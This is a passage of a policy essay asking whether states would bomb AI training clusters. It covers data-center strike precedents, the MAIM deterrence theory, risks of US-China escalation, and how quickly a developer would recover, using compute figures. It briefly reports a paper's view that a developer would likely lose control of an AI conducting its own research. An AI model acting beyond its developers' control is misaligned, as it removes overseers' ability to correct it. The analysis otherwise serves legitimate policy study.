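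Russia similarly claimed that Ukraine's armed forces used the data centers Russia had hit. Zelensky gave retaliation as his reason, but that is not enough on its own, since the 1977 protocol also forbids reprisals against civilian property. Ukraine would need to show that Yandex's sites contributed to Russia's war effort. It might be able to, but the fact that Yandex runs a popular taxi app is not evidence that they did.

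O'Brien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, expects governments to treat data centers as legitimate strategic targets from now on, and to attack them even in conflicts short of war. He may be right, but that would not make the attacks lawful. A state that bombed a training cluster in peacetime would first have to justify using force at all, as Israel tried and mostly failed to do in 1981.

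### How close these cases come to a strike on a training cluster

All the known attacks took place during open wars. Iran was already firing at bases, refineries and cities across the Gulf, and Russia and Ukraine had been at war for years. A government that loses a data center during a war has many other reasons to keep fighting, so these cases are weak evidence of whether it would retaliate for the same loss in peacetime.

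None of the attackers said that it wanted to stop an AI project, and each hit more than one site. Amazon's buildings in the Gulf were regional cloud facilities. Yandex's were more like an AI training cluster because they housed supercomputers, but the same sites also ran email and payment systems. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* estimates that the strikes on Russia will barely affect the global AI race, because Russia was so far behind. Destroying a leading developer's largest cluster could matter far more, since its many chips have to work together and customers' ordinary backups would not replace them.

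Iran announced its strikes and published photographs of the damage, and Zelensky took responsibility within days. Even if they had said nothing, millions of people would have noticed that their apps had stopped working. Assad could deny losing the Al Kibar reactor partly because nobody outside the project depended on it. A cluster used only for training would have fewer outside users than a cloud site, so its owner might find the loss easier to hide.

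## Would a state that lost one AI training cluster hold its fire?

People have proposed bombing training clusters for two reasons. The better-known proposal is a theory of deterrence between the United States and China. The other would use force, if necessary, to uphold a worldwide ban on advanced AI.

### Why anyone would bomb a data center

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, sets out the deterrence theory. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one country had it, that country could invent weapons faster than any other. It might learn to track every nuclear submarine and mobile missile launcher, or to shoot down any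 missile fired at it. Its rivals' nuclear weapons would then no longer protect them.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes how a country could pull far ahead of its rivals through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no humans involved. In the paper's example, an AI does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and its developer runs 10,000 copies that together design the next generation. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold overall, a decade of development would take a year, and a rival a few months behind could be hopelessly outclassed.

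The developer might also lose control of its AI, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider the likely result of a recursion at full speed. A rival therefore has reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails. They conclude that every major power would sabotage a threatening project before it was finished. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to try for dominance. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed itself.

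Bombing comes late in the plan that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. The first two columns of the table give the plan's steps, and the third gives a judgment on whether the two governments could stay silent, as Israel and Syria did in 2007.

| Step | What the attacker does | Could both governments keep quiet? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reads developers' messages and hacks their devices | Yes, because governments expect spying |
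| Covert sabotage | Steals model weights, spoils training runs, makes chips fail more often | Probably, because training runs also go wrong by themselves |
| Open cyberattack | Disables data centers or power plants, deletes code | Perhaps for a while |
| Physical attack | Strikes data centers or their power plants | Very unlikely |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks many data centers or threatens targets unrelated to AI | No |

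Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are "likely unnecessary", since hackers could do enough damage. But they still rely on the threat of such attacks, because no data center above ground can be defended against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as normal construction and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would be much less stable.

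MAIM has more in common with the Osirak raid than with MAD. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, explains that MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to disable a project before it becomes dangerous. The paper compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program and calls it preemption, though most MAIM strikes would be preventive.

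Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, made a separate proposal in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Time, 2023). He would shut down every large cluster of AI chips, limit the computing power anyone may use for training, and lower that limit over the years. Governments and armies would get no exemption. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at the risk of war.

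MAIM would preserve a balance between rivals and leave ordinary AI services alone, while Yudkowsky wants nobody to build the most advanced systems. A coalition would carry out the strike he proposes, so a small country that defied the ban would face most of the world's powers and would probably not hit back. The coalition would do little to discourage retaliation if the country outside the agreement were China or the United States. A reader who commented on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* argued that Osirak was not a precedent, since no treaty authorized that raid and governments never agreed to bomb anyone who built a reactor.

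### Two nuclear powers instead of Iraq and Syria

Iraq was too occupied with its war against Iran to retaliate in 1981. Syria would have lost a war with Israel in 2007, and the secrecy of the raid made it easier not to respond. The situation would be very different if China struck an American training cluster or the United States struck a Chinese one.

Either country could hit back hard. Each has nuclear weapons, powerful conventional forces and skilled hackers, and each has data centers for the other to attack. The obvious reply would be to destroy one of the attacker's clusters, which is proportionate and easy to explain, but the threat of that may not be enough to deter an attack. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, Karl Mueller of RAND compares such an exchange to trading a rook for the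 opponent's queen. A country that is losing the AI race might gladly give up its own cluster to destroy the leader's better one. To deter it, the leader would have to threaten something worse, and would be under pressure to carry out the threat if it were attacked anyway.

Nuclear weapons would make both sides more cautious. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". They say a government might still take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI were clearly improving at explosive speed.

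The victim would have the same fear of nuclear war after the attack. Few leaders would start one over a single building, and Mueller is certain that some attacks would be too limited or ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response. But nobody knows exactly which attacks would provoke one. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the United States said in 2018 it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They expect a missile strike on a data center to be even riskier.

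The victim would more likely use conventional weapons or cyberattacks and then look for a way to stop. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, did roughly this in February 2019, and their clash is a closer match for a strike on a nuclear power's cluster than either Israeli raid. Indian aircraft bombed what India called a militant training camp near Balakot, in Pakistan. India announced the raid and said it had avoided military and civilian targets. Pakistan said the bombs had killed nobody, but it sent aircraft to bomb Indian-held territory the next day, shot down an Indian jet and captured the pilot. It returned him two days later, and the crisis passed.

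Neither the United States nor China faces an enemy that would distract it as Iran distracted Iraq. The United States fought Iran in 2026 but never had to fear for its survival. But in a war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, each side might bomb the other's data centers along with many other targets, and losing one cluster would do little to change how hard either side fought.

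A physical attack would also be very hard to keep secret. Mueller thinks it safe to assume that no country could bomb American AI facilities anonymously. The largest clusters are well-known commercial sites that private satellites can photograph, and their owners answer to investors and customers. China controls its press and might try to hide the loss of a site used only for training, but that would work only if the attacker and everyone with a satellite stayed quiet too. Assad also had a treaty violation to hide, which a state that lost a cluster would not, because no treaty forbids training an AI model.

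The victim would have no secret to keep, so it could complain openly, as Iraq did in 1981. The UN Security Council responded to Iraq's complaint by unanimously condemning Israel. But the United States and China can each veto any resolution against themselves, so a state struck by either would lack one of the main ways to respond without force.

Any deaths would add to the pressure to respond. Data centers have technicians and guards on duty day and night, and most would be citizens of the country under attack. Saddam was losing thousands of soldiers at the front when Israel killed at most ten at Osirak. An American president would find it much harder not to respond if a strike killed ten technicians in Texas.

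The victim might also doubt that the attacker's aims were limited. A leading AI country has many data centers, so an attacker that destroyed one would have good reason to come back for others. The attacker's motive could also alarm the victim. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines what might drive a country to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed human abilities. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, rates the probability of war as low but finds that a country is relatively more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting it. A victim that suspected the attacker of protecting a monopoly would see the strike as part of a bid for dominance and have little reason to feel safe afterward.

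A missile strike could cause further alarm because early-warning systems cannot detect whether an incoming missile carries a nuclear warhead. The victim might therefore have to decide how to respond before it knew that the target was a data center.

Fear of a bigger war is the only reason for restraint in 1981 and 2007 that clearly applies to a strike on an AI training cluster. That fear would probably stop the victim from using nuclear weapons, but a smaller response would still be likely.

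### Two plans to bomb China's nuclear sites

The United States and the Soviet Union each considered bombing China's nuclear program in the 1960s, but neither did. Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) reports that President John F. Kennedy wondered aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy China's few nuclear facilities. His officials made contingency plans for air attacks and discussed a commando raid with the government on Taiwan. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) describes interest in a bombing that Washington and Moscow would pass off as an accident, and raises the question of how anyone could have staged one so deep inside China. Kennedy and his advisers were evidently looking for an attack they could deny.

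McGeorge Bundy, who was Kennedy's national security adviser, later dismissed all this as talk. Burr and Richelson show from declassified documents that it went beyond talk to spy flights, satellite photographs and an approach to Moscow, though the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused to help. In late 1963 a State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not seriously threaten American interests, and that attacking without Soviet support would do heavy political damage. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes the study's judgment that even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not remove the "basic asymmetry" between the United States and China.

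By late summer 1964, American intelligence expected a Chinese nuclear test soon. President Lyndon Johnson was running for election and wanted to avoid a confrontation. China tested its first bomb on 16 October. American analysts had assumed the bomb would use plutonium, but it used highly enriched uranium, so bombing China's unfinished plutonium reactor would not have prevented the test.

The Soviet Union threatened China in 1969, when China had nuclear weapons but few ways to deliver them. In March, fighting over an island in the Ussuri River killed dozens of soldiers. In August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites. The Nixon administration did not encourage one. In September, the Soviet and Chinese premiers met at Beijing's airport, and border talks began the next month.

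Moscow may have been bluffing to get China to negotiate, in which case the threat worked. If it was serious, it had good reasons to stop. A few Chinese bombs might have survived, and China could have fought a long war along an enormous border. The Soviet Union also had no assurance that the United States would stay out.

The American plans do show, as Hendrycks and colleagues argue, that fear of a rising rival leads governments to consider force, but the United States decided it could live with a Chinese bomb. Supporters of MAIM would answer that no country could safely live with a rival's superintelligence. But James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI is unlikely to let a country disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival or block every way of delivering a bomb. If he is right, the country that falls behind in AI will be weaker but still hard to conquer,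 so it has less reason to risk a strike.

The United States and the Soviet Union, which each considered attacking China's nuclear program in the 1960s, also wanted each other's consent, and neither got it. If the United States or China considered striking the other today, the target would be the only power whose consent mattered as much.

### What could keep a strike limited

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to build large data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would not endanger city residents. Al Kibar's remote location helped keep the 2007 raid contained. But a government that wants to protect its cluster may prefer a site near civilians, because a remote one is safer to bomb. Mueller mentions placing valuable sites near civilians as a way to make threats of retaliation more believable, because an attack there looks more likely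 to escalate.

An attacker could reduce casualties by warning the staff to leave, or by hitting the cooling equipment rather than the computer halls. But a warning would give the developer time to copy its model weights to another site. Olmert faced a similar problem in 2007, when he feared that a public demand would let Assad bring in air defenses.

A stated red line could help the victim understand why it was attacked and how to avoid another strike. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues that MAIM requires clear American warnings about destabilizing projects. But a public ultimatum can make restraint harder, because a leader who defied it and then did not retaliate for the strike would look weak at home. Israel wanted to spare Assad that embarrassment. A private warning would make it easier for both governments to back down.

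An international agreement could change the situation much more. If both countries had promised not to run certain kinds of AI project and had accepted inspections, a secret cluster would resemble Al Kibar. Its owner would have a reason to keep quiet about losing it, and other governments would have less sympathy. But no such agreement exists, and a country that broke one would try to make the cluster hard to find.

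Covert sabotage is the attack least likely to provoke retaliation. The results of training runs are hard to predict even when nothing goes wrong, so a developer might never learn why a model turned out badly. But Mueller warns that attacks small enough to deny may also achieve less.

### Knowing when to strike

A government can see enemy missiles coming, but AI tends to improve in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney ask which of those steps would justify an attack. A developer could advance this way without ever giving its rival a clear moment to act.

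Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line, and that red lines need not be exact. American generals have suggested that they would respond with nuclear weapons to a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody has taken down the American power grid, even though the generals have not said how destructive an attack would have to be.

Only the developer can easily see how much of its research AI does without human help, whereas everyone can see a blackout, so the power grid is a poor comparison. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering. A laboratory could gradually go from using AI as an assistant to leaving the research to it, and its own managers might find it hard to say when that had happened.

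Rivals would also have trouble seeing each other's progress. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that rivals can't learn enough by counting chips and data centers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed far less computing infrastructure than leading American ones, partly because of better algorithms. Arnold adds that research happens at many sites at once and that a breakthrough could happen too fast for spies to follow. Spying can also raise tensions, since an agent who can monitor a project can steal from it.

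Such gaps could lead a government to miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. In Arnold's example, American officials see China stockpiling chips, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and prepare to sabotage it, but China is only planning a national cloud service.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, because governments will spy on AI projects and prepare cyberattacks anyway. They expect a recursion to take months or years, long enough for rivals to notice and respond, and they think inspections could make each side's work easier to see.

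They are right that the dangers would exist anyway, but a policy of sabotage could make them worse. A developer that expects an attack has more reason to hide its work, as Iraq did after 1981. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a country which fortified its projects would have to spend heavily and would reveal its hostile intentions. Iraq did spend heavily on its secret program, yet outsiders failed to recognize it for almost ten years. Large training clusters are harder to hide than centrifuges because they need so much power and give off so much heat. Training would become easier to hide if developers learned to train leading models across many smaller sites.

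Poor information can also tempt governments to strike early. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked once it seems close to superintelligence, and so wants to attack first. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr quotes an earlier warning by him and two RAND colleagues about a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the American government on a sudden AGI breakthrough. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would have an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

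Hendrycks and Khoja think escalating in steps would reduce this danger, because mild sabotage would warn a rival long before anyone fired a missile. That could work for open cyberattacks, but covert sabotage is meant to look like an accident, so the victim might miss the warning.

Mazarr also doubts that the threat is credible, since neither country could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM only requires a rival to disable the project, so it does not depend on retaliation or on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage.

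That reply explains why the attacker would not need to threaten retaliation, but the victim could still retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to come to see a bid for superintelligence as a possible act of war, and sabotage as self-defense. Other countries might accept this, just as most of them let the raid on Al Kibar pass, but the government that had just lost its best cluster would be the hardest to persuade.

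Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse and harden its AI sites so that an attack would achieve less. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also want to make American AI development more resilient. MAIM, by contrast, works only while each side's projects remain vulnerable.

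A promise not to attack might not survive a real panic. Mazarr thinks such a panic is unlikely because superintelligence will probably arrive gradually and unevenly, without giving either country a sudden overwhelming lead. But leaders will act on what they believe about AI, true or not. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its military power. He concedes that AI companies have more influence over leaders' beliefs than the American government does, and that exaggeration helps these companies attract investment.

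## Would destroying one training cluster stop an AI project?

Osirak and Al Kibar were each the only reactor of its kind in its country. Leading AI developers usually train and test their models at several sites, and in 2026 they were adding computing power so quickly that most could have made up for the loss of any one site within months.

### The largest sites and who uses them

In late November 2026, the largest AI data center on a public list kept by the research group Epoch AI was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI. Its computing equipment could draw 1,246 megawatts, enough to power a city the size of San Diego. The next largest were an Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, at 1,037 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 megawatts.

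Colossus 2 had about 8 percent of the combined power of the 99 sites on Epoch AI's list. Its share of the world's AI computing was smaller, because the list covered only an estimated 44 percent of the total in September. These are outside estimates, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives about an 80 percent chance that a site's figure is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

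The ranking also changes quickly. In early November, New Carlisle was first and Colossus 2 second. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If an attacker spent a year planning a raid, a site with three times the computing power might open elsewhere in the meantime.

For a developer, the share of its own computing it would lose matters more. Epoch AI measures computing in H100 equivalents, which convert every AI chip into a number of Nvidia H100s based on how many calculations it can perform in theory. The totals below come from its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the last column divides the largest site's computing by the total.

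| Developer | Computing at end of 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Largest site in Epoch's data | Share at that site |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Fairwater Atlanta, 370,000, shared with Microsoft | 21% at most |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | New Albany, Ohio, 210,000 | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | New Carlisle, 470,000 | 39% |
| Meta | 996,000 | Prometheus, 410,000 by mid-January 2026 | 41% |
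| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, 280,000 each | 46% |

The shares are rough because the totals are uncertain. Anthropic's total could have been anywhere from 842,000 to 1,717,000, which would put New Carlisle's share between 27 and 56 percent. But the difference between Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI is too large to be measurement error. One raid could have knocked out nearly half of SpaceXAI's computing, but only just over an eighth of Google DeepMind's.

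Anthropic has since spread its computing across more sites. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a second Amazon campus in Mississippi that probably served Anthropic alone, and Epoch expected its computing to more than double by September 2026. In the spring Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI had built for itself.

### Training, experiments and users

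An AI developer uses its computers mainly to run experiments that show which methods are worth using, to carry out the final training run that produces a new model, and to answer users' requests. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its computing to serve users and half for research and development, including training. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and training that year and $2.7 billion on serving users, according to figures that Epoch AI drew from press reports.

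Final training runs account for a small part of AI developers' research and development computing costs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they went public. Final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of these costs at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. If OpenAI's proportion was the same in 2025, final runs made up about 5 percent of its total computing spending. Their share of the calculations performed was probably higher than their share of the costs, because chips sit idle more often between experiments.

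A developer that lost the cluster training its next model could move the work to chips it had been using for something else. If it stopped serving users, it could keep research and training at their old level as long as the strike left it with at least as much computing as they had been using. OpenAI used about half its computing for research and training at the end of 2025, so it could have lost about half without cutting either. Anthropic used about 60 percent, and losing the New Carlisle cluster would have left it with about 61 percent, roughly what it needed.

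Such a choice would be ruinous if it lasted long, because revenue from users pays for the chips. But developers already make milder versions of this choice. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped its video model Sora partly to free up computing power, and that Anthropic began metering use during busy weekday hours. A government that wanted a project to continue could also cover the lost revenue.

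### Copies that outlast the building

A training run adjusts a model's weights repeatedly, often for weeks or months. Chips fail frequently in a large cluster, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a file containing the weights and whatever else it needs to resume. After a failure, engineers restart from the latest checkpoint and lose only the work done since then. The same file would let them resume after an airstrike if a copy was stored elsewhere.

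A training checkpoint is easy to copy. The weights of a trillion-weight model, stored at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes and fit on a portable drive. A full checkpoint also includes running averages that guide the next adjustments to the weights, which in a common setup brings the total to about 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes. A connection carrying 100 gigabits per second could send that to another city in about 19 minutes. A developer that did this every six hours would lose at most about six hours of training progress if the cluster were destroyed, though it would still need another cluster to continue.

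An attacker would have to destroy the cluster before training finishes, because the developer can copy a finished model and run it at dozens of sites. Plutonium cannot be copied, so even a stock that escaped a raid would be a fixed amount that someone could find and seize. Even if the cluster were destroyed in time, the researchers would keep what they had learned.

Each extra copy of a checkpoint gives thieves another chance to steal it. Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A developer that feared theft more than an attack might keep its checkpoints in one well-guarded building, where a strike could destroy months of work. The strikes in the Gulf similarly destroyed data that Amazon's customers had stored nowhere else.

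### Training at several sites at once

Moving a large training run is harder than moving its checkpoint. In ordinary training, thousands of chips work on different examples, then combine their results before each adjustment to the model. Because this happens so often, developers put the chips close together and link them with very fast cables. Ten scattered groups of 50,000 chips therefore can't necessarily replace one group of 500,000.

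Developers can split a training run between distant sites by having the sites communicate less often. Each site adjusts its own copy of the model many times before the sites merge their copies. The copies diverge between merges, so the developer may need more computing to get an equally good model. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, is easier to split. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, and a remote site can run these and send back the results.

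China has built an optical network that could help a project spread training across several sites. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, an article from a company in the data center business, says the network connects 40 cities and lets separate sites work at 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center. That figure is a claim about the network, and the article gives no evidence that anyone has trained a leading model this way. If the figure is even roughly right for such training, no single Chinese site would be a bottleneck.

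Wildeford and Delaney say one reason sabotage might fail is that the developer could move training elsewhere. At present, a developer with one very large cluster and several small ones would probably lose some efficiency by moving, and one with two or three large clusters would lose much less.

### How long a developer would take to recover

A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose a developer's computing power doubles every D months and has reached C when a strike destroys a fraction f of it. The developer then has (1 − f) × C left.

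Suppose first that growth stays proportional to what survives, perhaps because the developer pays for new chips with what it earns from the old ones. After t months it has (1 − f) × C × 2^(t/D). Setting this equal to C gives the time to regain the old level:

t = D × log2(1/(1 − f))

Now suppose that chip deliveries continue as planned. Without the strike, the developer would have had C × 2^(t/D) after t months. It now has that amount minus the f × C that the strike destroyed. Setting the difference equal to C gives:

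t = D × log2(1 + f)

With D at 9 months, the results are:

| Share destroyed | Months to recover if growth is proportional to what survives | Months to recover if deliveries continue as planned |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 25% | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 40% | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| 50% | 9.0 | 5.3 |
| 90% | 29.9 | 8.3 |

The 40 percent row is close to the share Anthropic would have lost if New Carlisle had been destroyed at the end of 2025. If deliveries continue, recovery takes at most D, however much the attacker destroys, because the developer was already due to receive as much as its entire old stock within that time.

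A developer that has regained its old level of computing is still behind its original plan. If growth is proportional to what survives, a developer that loses half its computing stays nine months behind schedule permanently. If chip deliveries continue as planned, the initial nine-month delay shrinks to about three months after a year and one month after two, because the destroyed chips would by then have been a small part of the total.

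The nine-month doubling time is based on worldwide chip sales rather than any developer's stock of computing. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which doubles it roughly every nine months. Epoch AI's *AI chips* also reports that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which gives almost the same doubling time. OpenAI's computing grew faster, quadrupling in both 2024 and 2025. That is a doubling time of six months, which would shorten every delay in the table by a third.

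The calculation also assumes that growth continues at a steady rate, that the attacker doesn't return, and that surviving chips can do the work of the destroyed ones. It leaves out any computing that the developer could rent in an emergency, which could shorten the delay considerably. Colossus 1 had about 300,000 H100 equivalents when Anthropic agreed to rent it, nearly two-thirds of what New Carlisle had held a few months earlier.

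### When recovery would take longer

New chips need buildings with power and cooling. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and Epoch AI normally assumes that a site starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. A developer with other sites nearing completion could send its chips there, but one that had planned to install them all at the bombed campus might have to store them for a year or more, and then neither formula would apply.

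Rebuilding is also expensive. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs about $38 billion up front. Anthropic alone was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure by the third quarter of 2026, so it might be able to afford a replacement. But lenders and insurers would hesitate to back one that an enemy might bomb again. Amazon's slow recovery in the Gulf suggests that the danger of further attacks can delay repairs even for a very rich company.

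Chips were also scarce in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five leading developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. They could bid for the rest, but other customers wanted it too, and the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30 percent by May. A strike that removed several hundred thousand chips would push prices up further, and competitors unconnected to the project would also pay more.

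Recovery would be slowest in a country that cannot freely buy chips. American export controls keep the best chips from China. Even counting the chips it makes itself, China has received only about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, compared with 72 percent for the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produced a hundred times as many by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output. One of the main obstacles is high-bandwidth memory, which these chips need in large amounts. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as its domestic supply, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

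In both formulas, the delay is proportional to the doubling time, D. If a Chinese developer's computing doubled every 18 months, a pace chosen only for illustration, losing half of it would set the developer back 18 months or 10.5 months, depending on the formula. At that pace, the United States could expect more delay from a strike on a major Chinese site than China could from destroying the same share of an American developer's computing.

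### When a few months could matter

Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025. By the calculation above, losing half its computing would delay an American developer by five to nine months, which could erase that lead. But the strike would delay only one company. New Carlisle held less than 8 percent of the combined computing of the five leading American developers at the end of 2025. Either formula gives a delay of about a month when applied to all five together.

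Delaying the company would help China less than it seems, because four American competitors would keep working. China would have to attack several companies rather than one facility to set back the United States as a whole.

A month's delay might still matter if AI had begun to do most AI research. In the scenario that Hendrycks and colleagues use to explain MAIM, research goes ten times as fast as now, so a three-month delay would mean losing two and a half years of progress at today's speed. The chips used for training would also run the AI researchers, so losing those chips would slow both the search for better methods and the training of the next model. A strike timed for that moment could set a project back further than the table suggests. But it would have to hit the leading company, and outsiders might not know which one that was.

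An attacker might also want a few months' delay for reasons other than winning, such as negotiating a limit on AI development. The delay would help only if the victim was willing to negotiate after losing its best site. The victim might instead use the time to make its program harder to attack.

### Spreading out and digging in

After Osirak, Iraq gave up on a reactor that Israel could see and spread its work over several secret sites. An AI developer could spread out its computing without changing its methods. If it divided its computing equally among ten sites, losing one would delay it by about six weeks at most, by the calculation above. Developers already use several sites because no one location has enough electricity and land for everything they want to build, so a strike would speed up a move they are already making.

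After the Osirak strike, Iraq had to learn the harder work of enriching uranium. An AI developer that lost a training cluster would give up some efficiency and spend more on cables, but its engineers would still be doing familiar work with familiar chips, so the strike would not delay it by forcing it onto a slower technical route.

Hardening is less attractive because an underground data center would take a long time to build and would still depend on equipment that an enemy could hit. A gigawatt of computing equipment gives off about a gigawatt of heat, which pumps and cooling units must carry to the surface. The site would also need power lines and substations. An attacker that couldn't reach the chips could still shut them down until this equipment was repaired.

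### Hiding a program that uses a city's power

Epoch AI finds data centers through company announcements, news reports and satellite images, then estimates their size from their permits and cooling equipment. This works in China too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with about 170 megawatts of computing equipment and 81,000 H100 equivalents, about 5 percent of what Colossus 2 had. The estimate relies partly on satellite images and Huawei's disclosures. A major intelligence service can presumably do better than a small research group working from public information.

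Epoch says smaller data centers are harder to find, and it generally leaves out those that will have less than about 100 megawatts when complete. A developer could split a cluster the size of Colossus 2 among 25 sites of 50 megawatts. Each site would still use as much electricity as a small city such as Albany, New York, so the local power company and the neighbors would know something was there.

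An attacker would not necessarily know what a data center was for. From outside, one that trains a dangerous model may look like one that stores photographs or runs a shopping site, and a single building can do all of these. A government could hide a secret project inside ordinary commercial data centers in plain view, much as Iraq did with its enrichment machines. Instead of finding large buildings, the attacker would then have to find out which customers were using them, and a second strike would be more likely to hit civilian services.

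Chip supply also limits secrecy, especially for a country starting from nothing. It would have to buy hundreds of thousands of chips from a handful of suppliers. Epoch uses customs records to estimate how many chips go to each country, and an unexplained purchase of that size would be hard to miss. A country that already has millions of chips can secretly reassign some of them without buying any. China could also divert some of Huawei's chips to a hidden project, but that would leave fewer for its other developers.

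### Nationalizing what remains

The government's quickest response might be to take over other companies' computers and assign them to the damaged project. In the United States, it would have to deal with only a few owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch roughly estimates that the world had 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents of working AI computing at the end of 2025. If 72 percent of that was in the United States, the country had 8.6 to 11.5 million, and replacing everything Anthropic had at New Carlisle would have taken only 4 to 5 percent of it. With that much computing, the project would be back at its old level as soon as engineers had the chips working together, far sooner than either formula predicts.

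Taking over other companies' chips to replace a destroyed cluster would be complicated. Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips need different software, and a project built for one kind might take months to adapt to another. Anthropic already uses all three, so it would adapt more easily than most. The owners would want compensation, their customers would lose service, and some would go to court. But after an enemy bombed an American company, the government would probably have enough support to go ahead.

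After a strike, the project might resume with more money and secrecy, as Iraq's nuclear program did after Osirak. A commercial developer has to release products and answer to customers, which gives rivals some idea of what it can do. Under government control, it could stop releasing models and devote all its computing to research, and the attacker would know less about the project than before the strike.
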